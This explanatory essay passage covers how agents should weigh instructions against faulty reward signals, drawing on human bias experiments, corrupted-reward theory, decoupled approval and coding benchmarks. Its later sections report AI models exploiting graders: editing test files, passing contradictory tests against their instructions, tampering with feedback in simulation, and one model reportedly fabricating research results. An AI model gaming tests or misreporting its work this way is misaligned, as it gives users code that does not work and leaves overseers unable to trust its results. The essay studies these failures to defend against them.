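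The symbols, A to F, were Japanese characters that appeared in three pairs: AB, CD and EF. In each pair, the first symbol earned a reward more often than the second, and C and D had the same reward probabilities as E and F. When participants first saw D, they also read on the screen, "This symbol has the best chance of being correct," although C was better. They then made 240 choices with feedback, 80 for each pair, in four equal blocks.

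A typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time for the EF pair and about 43% of the time for the CD pair. For CD, the rate rose from about 36% in the first block to about 49% in the last. (These percentages come from converting the study's regression coefficients.) After 80 choices between C and D, participants had therefore learned just enough to cancel out the hint and reach roughly the 50% at which someone who had never seen it would have started.

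The hint still affected choices in a final test without feedback, which had 90 trials and included new pairings. Participants chose D over F about 83% of the time, although the two had earned rewards equally often. Against a better symbol, they rejected F about 79% of the time but D only about 53%.

People differed widely in how long they followed the hint. Seven participants who shared a combination of two gene variants showed no sign of learning to prefer C, and all seven chose D over F every time in the final test. Seven people are too few to establish a genetic effect, but their results show that some people never gave up the false belief, which can't be seen from the average.

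Two features of the study may have affected how long the hint influenced participants. Everyone received $20 regardless of performance, so participants had little incentive to question the hint. About two-thirds also received weak electrical brain stimulation while they learned. One type slowed participants' shift away from the hint early in training, but neither type had a significant overall effect.

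Trusting a hint like this isn't necessarily foolish. Michael Frank, who worked on the 2009 study, suggested that the bias may be a by-product of a system that makes learning more efficient (quoted in Brown University, 2011).

### Three models of the bias

Tardiff and colleagues compared three models of how the hint affects people. All three are easiest to understand as changes to a standard learner, which keeps an estimate Q(s) of how often each symbol s earns a reward. After choosing a symbol and receiving a reward r of 1 or 0, the learner updates the estimate:

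Q(s) ← Q(s) + α[r − Q(s)].

The learning rate α can be different for gains and losses. The learner chooses C over D with probability

P(C) = exp(Q(C)/τ) / [exp(Q(C)/τ) + exp(Q(D)/τ)],

where τ controls how random its choices are.

In the first model, the hint changes how people learn. The learner multiplies α by a factor of at least 1 when D earns a reward and divides α by another such factor when D earns nothing, so results that confirm the hint count for more than results that contradict it.

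In the red-box example with a manager who wants blue, red boxes earn a reward 20% of the time. If the robot doubles its learning rate for rewarded red boxes and halves it for unrewarded ones, its estimate for red settles around 0.5 instead of 0.2. More deliveries don't correct this, because the robot weighs each new result with the same bias.

In the second model, the learner counts D's gains and losses accurately but demands a certain level of confidence before it abandons D. It represents its belief about D's reward rate as a probability distribution with mean μ(D) and standard deviation σ(D), and chooses the other symbol with probability

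P(C) = exp(0.5/τ) / [exp(0.5/τ) + exp((μ(D) + φσ(D))/τ)].

The learner favours D until its mean is more than φ standard deviations below 0.5, the level of chance. As results accumulate, σ(D) shrinks and so does the bias. With φ = 1, one reward in five red deliveries is enough to make the robot favour blue. With φ = 3, it takes about 20 deliveries with four rewards. At this reward rate, the number of deliveries needed grows roughly with the square of φ, so a robot that remembers every result will eventually favour blue for any finite φ.

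The version that Tardiff and colleagues fitted also gives older results less weight. If the robot retained only about ten deliveries' worth of evidence, σ would stay large, and with φ = 3 the robot would usually keep favouring red.

The third model, which was new in this study, leaves learning alone and adds a fixed bonus ρ to D at the moment of choice:

P(C) = exp(Q(C)/τ) / [exp(Q(C)/τ) + exp((Q(D) + ρ)/τ)].

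The learner may know that C earns more and still prefer D if the difference is smaller than ρ. ρ has the same form as the constant penalty for departing from a language-derived policy. The robot in that example, which was indifferent between the colours at α = 0.27, in effect had a ρ of 0.6 in favour of red.

The table compares the three mechanisms with an ordinary task prior for a robot that has received a wrong instruction, assuming the robot tries both colours often enough to learn about them.

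| How the wrong instruction acts | Red earns a reward 20% of the time, blue 80% | Red earns a reward 45% of the time, blue 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Task prior of 0.90 for red | Switches to blue after about 3 deliveries | Switches after about 110 deliveries |
| Learning rate doubled for red successes and halved for red failures | Switches, but values red at 0.50 | Keeps preferring red, which it values at 0.77 |
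| Required confidence of φ = 3, with perfect memory | Switches after about 20 red deliveries | Switches after about 900 red deliveries |
| Fixed bonus of ρ = 0.3 for red | Switches | Keeps preferring red |

When the rewards differ greatly, all four robots switch, so a test with an obvious mistake could not show whether the instruction's influence fades. The designer would need to run a long test with similar reward rates. Only the robots with a task prior or a confidence requirement would then follow the evidence over the instruction.

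### Which model fits people best

Tardiff and colleagues fitted the models to each person's choices and compared them by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and on which lower values are better.

| Model | Training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 27,706 | 10,129 |
| Biased learning | 27,626 | 9,756 |
| Required confidence | 27,630 | 10,321 |
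| Fixed bonus at the moment of choice | 27,392 | 9,433 |

The fixed bonus fitted best in both phases. A second analysis estimated the probability that each model described the most people. For the final test, that probability was close to 1 for the fixed bonus. For training, it was 0.65 for the fixed bonus and 0.34 for the confidence requirement, so the fixed bonus's lead in training is less secure than the table suggests. However, a person's fitted ρ predicted how badly they did on the CD pair much better than their fitted φ (correlations of −0.66 and −0.23).

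Other research supports biased learning. Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, found that gene variants linked to learning from good and bad outcomes predicted how much people inflated outcomes that agreed with the instructions and neglected those that disagreed. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* likewise concludes from earlier studies that instructions affect how people process outcomes, rather than the decision itself. Tardiff and colleagues acknowledge that both mechanisms may operate at once, but expect that a model containing both would be hard to fit reliably.

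Even if the bias acts at the moment of choice, the experiment can't establish that it is permanent. Participants were still improving on the CD pair in the last block, and 80 choices may be too few to tell a fixed bonus from one that fades slowly. The only model with a fading bias also used a different kind of learner, which may explain its poorer fit. Tardiff and colleagues suggest giving the standard learner a bonus that varies.

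### Misleading labels and language models

Austin, Suleman and Cheung ran a comparable test on three language models in *Semantic Bandits* (2026). A model chose ten times among three options, which paid an average of 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main runs, each option paid exactly its average every time. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had chosen each option and the average points that option had paid.

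Some of the names the researchers gave the options were random strings, such as "f4tjo5", and others were ranks ("Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"). The rank names were either correct or misleading. In the misleading version, the highest and lowest were swapped.

The table shows regret in a scenario that described the task as a plain choice between options with unknown rewards. A regret of 0 means the model always chose the best option, and 1 means it always chose the worst. UCB1 is a standard algorithm that ignores names.

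| | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB1 scored 0.15 because it tried each option once and then kept choosing the best. Qwen did almost as well when the options were named with random strings. It did better with helpful names because it chose "Highest Reward" from the start and never tried anything else. When the names were misleading, it scored badly for the same reason, trying only 1.7 of the three options on average.

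In many of these runs, Qwen may never have received evidence that the name was wrong. A reward of 25 points contradicts the name "Highest Reward" only if the model has seen a higher reward elsewhere. The high regret therefore came more from failing to test the name than from disregarding the rewards. In this respect, the models resemble the video-game players who avoided harmless green blocks because of a false warning. In the most extreme case, a scenario about recommending clothes, OLMo chose the option misleadingly named "Highest Reward" every time in all ten runs.

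The sign of the reward also made a large difference. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 points from every reward, which made all the rewards negative but kept the gaps between the options the same. With misleading rank names, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28. The models were apparently more likely to try another option after a loss than after a small gain.

People can show a similar pattern. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which participants chose between two identical options. A first phase had shown one option more often, which created a false impression. Participants corrected this impression when their choices won points 25% of the time, but kept it when their choices won points 75% of the time. An agent that earns a modest reward for following a wrong instruction may therefore be less likely to discover the mistake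 than one that is losing points.

### Gemini's exceptions and the limits of the test

The names affected Gemini much less in most conditions, but this may not be due to the model itself. Austin and colleagues limited the two open models to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly 100 words) per choice and let Gemini reason without limit.

Gemini also did worse on harder versions of the task. With five options instead of three, misleading rank names raised its regret to 0.60. In the clothing scenario, the options were garments, and the prompt described the user's preferences and the climate. When the garments that seemed right for the weather had the lowest rewards, Gemini's regret was 0.56.

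In one of these runs, the climate was cold, but a tank top would have earned 75 points. Gemini had earned 50 points from a midweight T-shirt and 25 from a flannel shirt, and it had never tried the tank top. It wrote that the tank top was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and a poor candidate for exploration. It then went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that two trials were not many and the shirt's true average might be higher. Rejecting the tank top kept Gemini from collecting the evidence that would have corrected it, and returning to the flannel shirt discounted evidence it already had, as in the biased-learning model. But this is a single run, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its choice.

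Each condition had only ten runs, and Austin and colleagues say firm statistical conclusions would require more. Ten choices per run are also too few to show whether the rewards would eventually have overcome the names.

The models were relatively small, and it is unclear from the results how larger ones would behave. With misleading rank names, Qwen3's regret was 0.95 at 8 billion parameters, 0.49 at 14 billion and 0.79 at 32 billion. Stronger models that reason at length might explore enough to find the best option, as Gemini usually did, or they might rely on the words again once the task becomes difficult.

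The option name "Highest Reward" is closer to the false hint about symbol D than to an instruction, since both are claims about which option earns the most. The prompt told the models to maximise their reward, not to choose the option with that name. A direct order to choose an option could have a stronger effect, because a model trained to follow instructions might follow it even when it predicts a lower reward. Coding agents face this more direct conflict when their tests contradict their instructions.

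### Whether a warning helps

Austin and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt that action names might be misleading and might not match the rewards. In a third version, they added "Make sure to explore". The table shows how much reward Qwen lost on average in the plain scenario with rank names, where it could lose at most 500 points.

| Prompt | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
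| No warning | 0 | 395 |
| Warning | 32.5 | 235 |
| Warning and instruction to explore | 82.5 | 122.5 |

Both additions helped when the names were misleading and hurt when they were correct. As with prior strength, the best choice depends on how often the words are wrong. On these averages, Qwen does best without a warning if fewer than about 17% of the sets of names are misleading, with the warning alone between about 17% and 31%, and with both the warning and the instruction to explore above that. But UCB1 ignores the names and loses 75 points either way, so a designer would do better to use it than any version of the prompt once more than about 21% of the sets are misleading.

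The warning had less consistent effects elsewhere. In the clothing scenario with misleading garments, it cut Gemini's loss from 277.5 points to 90. In a farming scenario, where the worst field was called "Productive Grassland" and the best "Arid Desert", it raised Qwen's loss from 137.5 to 225. In the clothing scenario with misleading rank names, OLMo lost all 500 points without the warning, 432.5 with it, and 125 when the prompt also told it to explore. Some of these differences could be due to chance, given the number of runs.

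A designer can lower prior strength by adding a warning to the prompt, but can't specify by how much. The warning's effect depends on the model and the task, so the designer has to measure it in each case, with both correct and misleading instructions.

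## Instructions as a check on a faulty reward signal

A robot that sees many red boxes go unrewarded should conclude that the manager wants blue ones, provided the scanner is accurate. If the scanner rewards the wrong colour, the same reasoning leads the robot to the wrong task, and more deliveries make it more confident in that mistake.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this problem with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It adds a corruption function C to the ordinary model, which turns the true reward of each state into the observed reward:

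R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C_s maps the true reward, Ṙ, to the observed reward, R̂, and leaves it unchanged where the reward channel works. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s returns the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. The designer judges the agent by Ṙ, though the agent observes only R̂.

Unlike noise, corruption of this kind does not average out, however many rewards the agent collects.

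### Why more rewards cannot reveal the fault

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this model, with regret measured in true reward rather than observed reward. If any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first world's true reward is Ṙ, the mirror world has a true reward of 1 − Ṙ and a corruption function that cancels the difference, so both worlds produce the same observed rewards. For example, the manager wants blue boxes and the scanner works in one world, while in its mirror the manager wants red boxes and the scanner swaps the colours. Over ten deliveries, a robot that always delivers blue boxes earns a total true reward of 8 on average in the first world and 2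 in the second. Any other policy also earns a total of 10 across the two worlds, while the best policy for each world earns 8. The two regrets therefore add up to 6, so at least one of them is 3 or more.

An agent could try to allow for corruption by treating the reward as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward that a person has designed as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the context the designer had in mind.

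But Everitt and colleagues show that using reward as evidence is not enough on its own. Their Bayesian agent maximises expected true reward in an easy setting, where it can reach every state, most states have a fairly high true reward, and it knows that only a few are corrupt. In some such problems with n risky states, its average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, close to the worst possible.

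The agent fails because it learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If it observes a reward of 1 in the shower, its only evidence about the shower comes from the sensor that the shower has broken. Visiting the kitchen gives it no further evidence about the shower. The agent may suspect that one of its readings is wrong, but it cannot determine which, so it settles on the state with the highest observed reward.

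### Evidence from outside the corrupted state

Decoupled feedback removes this obstacle because it lets the agent learn about the value of a state or action without being in that state or taking that action.

Suppose the house robot knows that at most one of two rooms corrupts its readings, and that each room is worth either 0 or 1. It reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both readings could be right, both rooms could be worth 0, or both could be worth 1. Now suppose the robot receives a report from each room covering both rooms, and both reports give the kitchen 0 and the shower 1. If either value were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1.

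Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's value either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the maximum number of corrupt places. If at most two places are corrupt, five reports are enough because at least three must be correct. Stories about human life and careful human evaluations can meet this condition because people can describe a state from almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case because the supervisor's actions mostly provide information about nearby states.

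An instruction given beforehand has the same property. The manager says "deliver red boxes" before the robot has scanned anything, so neither the scanner nor the robot's choice of box can alter the message. The instruction also breaks the tie between the mirror worlds, because its wording favours red by 9 to 1. But it doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the manager is sometimes wrong, so the robot still has to weigh a possible mistake by the manager against a possible fault in the scanner.

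### A 5% chance of a faulty scanner

Let p be the prior probability of the red task, which is 0.90 after the instruction. Let c be the probability that the scanner has a lasting fault that makes it reward 80% of blue boxes and 20% of red ones, whatever the task is. Whether the scanner is faulty does not depend on what the manager wants.

Each unrewarded red box is four times as likely if the scanner pays for blue, so after n of them in a row the odds of red to blue are

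p[(1 − c)/4ⁿ + c] to (1 − p).

The first term in the brackets covers a working scanner and shrinks towards zero as failures accumulate. The second covers a faulty scanner and does not shrink, because a faulty scanner predicts the failures exactly as well as the blue task does. In the limit, the probability that the task is red is

pc / (pc + 1 − p).

With c = 0.05, this is 0.045 / 0.145, or about 0.31. Out of 1,000 managers who give the instruction, 900 want red boxes, and 45 of those 900 have a faulty scanner. The other 100 want blue boxes. An endless run of failures rules out everyone except these 145 managers, but it cannot distinguish the 45 with faulty scanners from the 100 who want blue boxes.

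| Unrewarded red boxes in a row | Probability of red if c = 0 | If c = 0.05 | If c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.496 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

The instruction prevails permanently when the limit is above one half, that is, when pc > 1 − p. The fault probability c must exceed 1/9 (about 0.11) when p = 0.90, but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99.

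A 5% chance of a fault does not change which box the robot picks, since it still switches to blue after two failures, but it does make an independent check more valuable. If the robot trusted the scanner completely, it would soon be almost certain of blue and would gain almost nothing from a check. Allowing for a fault leaves a 31% chance that the manager wants red, so finding out for certain would be worth about 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.19 in true reward per delivery, which may justify asking the manager.

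Above the threshold, the robot follows the instruction even when the scanner contradicts it. This protects against a faulty scanner but also prevents a working one from correcting a mistaken instruction. With c = 0.15, the robot delivers red boxes forever, including for the 100 managers in 1,000 who want blue. This is still better on average than switching, which would fail the 135 managers who want red and have a faulty scanner.

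The limit depends on the kind of fault. If each scan had a separate 5% chance of going wrong, the faults would be ordinary noise, and enough failures would drive the probability of red to zero. A scanner that gave rewards at random would not create a lower limit either, because a long run of mostly unrewarded red boxes fits the blue task better than random rewards. Only a lasting fault that imitates the other task keeps the robot in doubt. If such a fault swapped the colours in either direction, the instruction would prevail when c was above 1 − p, that is, when the scanner was more likely to be wrong than the manager.

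The designer has to estimate c from something other than the rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem when inferring goals from human behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, they collect behaviour from tasks with known rewards and train a model to predict the reward from it. A warehouse could likewise estimate c by auditing 100 scanners and counting the faulty ones. The estimate holds only if the scanners in use resemble the audited ones.

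### Checking the scanner directly

An independent observation can help where further scans cannot. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested whether language models can use one. The test was a game in which one of two options earns a point and a reporter announces the result of each choice. After four rounds, the winning option may switch, the reporter may start reversing every result, or both may happen. The reports are identical if only the winning option switches or if only the reporter starts lying.

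The model also received a verified record of the actual reward from one later round. Because a lying reporter lies in every later round, this record is enough to show whether the reporter is lying. The model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

| Share of correct verdicts | Reporter lying | Reporter honest, payouts unchanged | Reporter honest, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
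| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

The models identified nearly every liar but often classified an honest reporter as one. The clearest case is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made this mistake 38% of the time when nothing had changed, although it answered every such question correctly when the prompt stated the answer. Some of the errors in the last column may come from misreading, since Llama answered only 74% of those questions correctly even when the prompt stated the answer.

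A correct verdict often did not lead to the right choice either. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new options gave a reward. In histories where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they chose the right new option at most 20% of the time. Llama did so more often, but still less than half the time. These older models answered in one step, and a model that reasons first might do much better. For a warehouse robot, ordinary code could compare the record with the scan and apply the verdict.

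### Decoupled approval

An instruction given once cannot cover everything that comes up during training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a way to keep collecting decoupled feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its later consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest rating. Each step works as follows:

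1. The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently samples a second action from the same policy and asks the supervisor about that one.
3. It receives the rating, which the first action may have corrupted.
4. It uses the rating to change only the probability of the action it asked about.

Suppose the robot can either deliver a red box, which the supervisor rates 1, or bump the scanner, which the supervisor rates 0. Bumping the scanner adds 10 to the next rating, and the robot chooses each action half the time. If the robot asks for a rating of the action it takes, bumping scores 10 and delivering scores 1, so it learns to bump. If it asks for a rating of an independently chosen action, half of all ratings gain 10, whichever action is being rated. Delivering then averages 6 and bumping 5, which preserves the supervisor's preference.

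Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock, and taking it ends the episode. The agent's feedback depends on the distance between two blocks in the room, so the agent can change its feedback by moving them. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

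| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
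| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that maximises only the next rating has no reason to look for the blocks, although it may move them if it comes across them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by about half or more. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

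The ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment does not show how well people would rate actions that the agent never took. The mathematical guarantee also requires the corruption to add the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. Decoupled approval protects against an agent that disturbs its feedback, but not against a channel that is already biased towards one answer. The faulty scanner in the red-box example favours blue, and if the same fault affected the ratings, a question about blue boxes would get an inflated answer even while the robot was delivering red ones.

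### How the check can fail

The instruction works as a check only if it favours one task over the other. If the manager says "deliver the boxes the customer needs", the words are equally likely under both tasks and p stays at 0.5. With c = 0.05, the limit falls from 0.31 to about 0.05, and no fault probability below 1 would make red prevail. An instruction can also be clear about the colour but vague about which part of the box should be that colour. "Deliver red boxes" can expose a scanner that rewards blue cardboard, but not one that rewards red cardboard when the manager meant red labels.

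The agent must also be unable to influence the instructor. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which might learn to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that learns human values from stories and finds a state where all the stories it receives are about its own greatness. The robot cannot change an instruction it has already received, but it may affect the next one. If the manager checks the scanner's totals each evening and orders more of whatever scored well, he will soon ask for blue boxes because the scanner is faulty. Keeping the first instruction avoids this, but the robot may then follow an outdated order.

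Finally, the two sources must not share an error, as they would if both took the colour from the same order sheet. After ten rewarded red boxes, a robot that treats the two sources as independent calculates odds of about 9 million to 1 that the colour is red. If all the manager's errors come from the sheet, the correct odds are still 9 to 1. Everitt and colleagues note that even decoupled feedback cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one where every source is corrupt in the same way.

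Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a trade-off for an agent that trusts its two sources whenever they agree. It can act confidently and ask fewer questions, but it has less protection when both sources are wrong.

### Which source should prevail

One reason to favour the instruction is that optimisation tends to find faults in the reward. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Few routes score highly while losing the race, but the agent chose one because of its high score. The reward is therefore more likely to be faulty for the behaviour an agent settles on than for behaviour picked at random. This selection effect does not apply to an instruction given before the search began.

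Everitt and colleagues also propose quantilisation, a remedy that needs no second source. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of picking the state with the highest observed reward. In a small grid with four good squares and one corrupt one, a standard learner averaged a true reward of 0.01, while a quantilising agent averaged up to 0.77. With only one good square, the quantilising agent averaged at most 0.38. The method needs many good options for each corrupt one, so it is little help to a robot that chooses between two colours.

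The main argument against always following the instruction is that people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and infers the person's preferences from all the orders it has received. If the person sometimes gives a poor order, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. For example, after nine careful orders, it can recognise that the tenth is a mistake. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from orders, although it takes longer to learn because each order carries less information.

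The result reverses when the robot's model of the reward leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the manager sends the warehouse robot on a long route because the short one has a wet floor, a robot that models only colour and speed will treat the order as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct model.

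Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether they would have led it to take the ordered action. With a good model, they nearly always would, so frequent mismatches suggest that features are missing, and the robot then keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

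The study's robot learns only from orders, with no separate reward, so the study does not directly settle how to handle a conflict between a manager and a scanner. But a robot that assumes c = 0 has the same weakness as one with a missing feature. Its model cannot represent a broken scanner, so it treats every failure as evidence against the manager. Allowing for a possible fault makes the robot more obedient, and a 5% fault probability has no downside in the red-box example when the scanner works.

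The harm done by each mistake also matters. If wrongly delivering a blue box does three times as much harm as wrongly delivering a red one, the robot should follow the instruction permanently once 3pc exceeds 1 − p. This happens when the fault probability is above about 4%, so at 5% the robot should keep delivering red boxes.

The robot may not have to resolve the conflict straight away. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an agent with conflicting evidence should keep working but stop before any action that would prevent it from achieving one of the plausible goals. The warehouse robot could carry a blue box as far as the dock, where someone can still send it back, and wait for confirmation before loading it onto the lorry.

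## Language models whose grader contradicts their instructions

A coding agent can face the same conflict as a robot whose scanner rewards the wrong colour. A user describes in words what a program should do, and automated tests score the result. If the tests are wrong, the agent can pass them only by departing from the description. Unlike the robot, the agent can often read the tests, so it may notice the error before it submits its code.

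### Coding tasks with impossible tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often language models pass tests that contradict their instructions. They started from two existing collections of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, while SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software projects with many files. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

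- The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. If the description implies that the answer is 2, the test might demand 3.
- The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a copy that demands a different result, so the two tests contradict each other.

For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that passed with the project's own correct repair or with no repair at all. This left 349 tasks in each version. They also used 103 LiveCodeBench problems without this check.

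Each model's prompt included instructions to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it. A program that follows the description can't pass the tests, so a model's pass rate is the share of tasks on which it broke the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only three (2.9%) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although the newer Claude models had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

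The 54% is stronger evidence than the 76%. A single altered test could be a clue to what the user wants, just as unrewarded red boxes can be a clue that the manager meant blue. A model that adopts the test's answer may be making a reasonable guess, even though the prompt told it not to. But two tests that contradict each other can't both describe what the user wants, so a program that passes both doesn't help the user.

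### How much the wording matters

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. One of the looser prompts told the model only to implement the function as described and leave the tests unchanged. The strictest also told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found any, and not shape its code to pass them.

With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the problems. The strictest prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still passed 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect how many of the unaltered problems the models solved.

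The looser prompts leave the model to decide whether the description or the tests are wrong. The strict prompt tells it in advance to follow the description, much as a manager might tell the robot to ignore the scanner whenever it conflicts with the order. But wording had less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

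An explicit ban on exploits can also fail when the grader is exploitable but doesn't contradict the instruction. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, others told the model to follow them, and others explicitly forbade exploits. In some games, the models used the loopholes even when the prompt forbade it.

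### Hiding the tests and letting the agent stop

Designers can also change what the agent is able to do. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer consult the correct tests. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored most of this loss. Read-only access worked well at preventing passes on the impossible tasks for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly passed them by editing the test files, but less well for models that used other methods.

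Letting models resubmit after feedback on a failure had the opposite effect. It raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average pass rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

The researchers then let the models end a run immediately by flagging an error in the task and asking for a person to intervene. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The drop in performance on the original tasks was fairly small.

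The original prompt had already told the models to stop if the tests were flawed, but the program kept returning failures and asking for another attempt. The flag gave the models a way to stop that the program accepted. For GPT-5 on these tasks, the flag reduced the rate much more than the strict wording, which had cut it by only 12 percentage points. In ordinary work, the designer would also need to know how often the agent raises the flag when the tests are correct.

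Checking the work afterwards is less reliable. Claude models that reviewed the transcripts detected 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case the reviewer missed, the agent had justified obeying a wrong test as a way to keep older software working.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the figures for their successors come from different tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on two sets of impossible tasks, one for coding and one for operating a computer through its screen.

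| Share of impossible tasks on which the model exploited the grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction against exploits | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, instruction against exploits | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, instruction against exploits | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction made Mythos Preview exploit the grader less often on both sets of tasks, but Opus 4.6 exploited it more often on the computer tasks when the prompt told it not to. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 problems, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the results give no reason to think that newer models have stopped exploiting graders or that an instruction is enough to prevent it.

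The evaluation group METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered neither figure reliable.

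The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, depending only on whether a run has to obey the rules as well as satisfy the scoring program. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes, also mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

Models from more than one developer have this problem. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of agents' successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure can't be compared directly with ImpossibleBench's, because METR's tasks have honest solutions. An agent that cheats on them may have failed to find an honest solution, or may have found cheating easier.

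### Training with a faulty grader

In all these tests, the model's weights stay fixed. A failed test gives the model information and may lead it to try something else, but does not affect how it handles the next task. In reinforcement learning, a passed test changes the weights, so whatever the model did to pass becomes more likely.

Like the agents that learned how far to trust instructions, these models get no separate reward for obedience. If the prompt forbids exploits but the grader rewards them, the model gets more reward by ignoring the prompt. At first, the ban only makes the model less likely to try an exploit.

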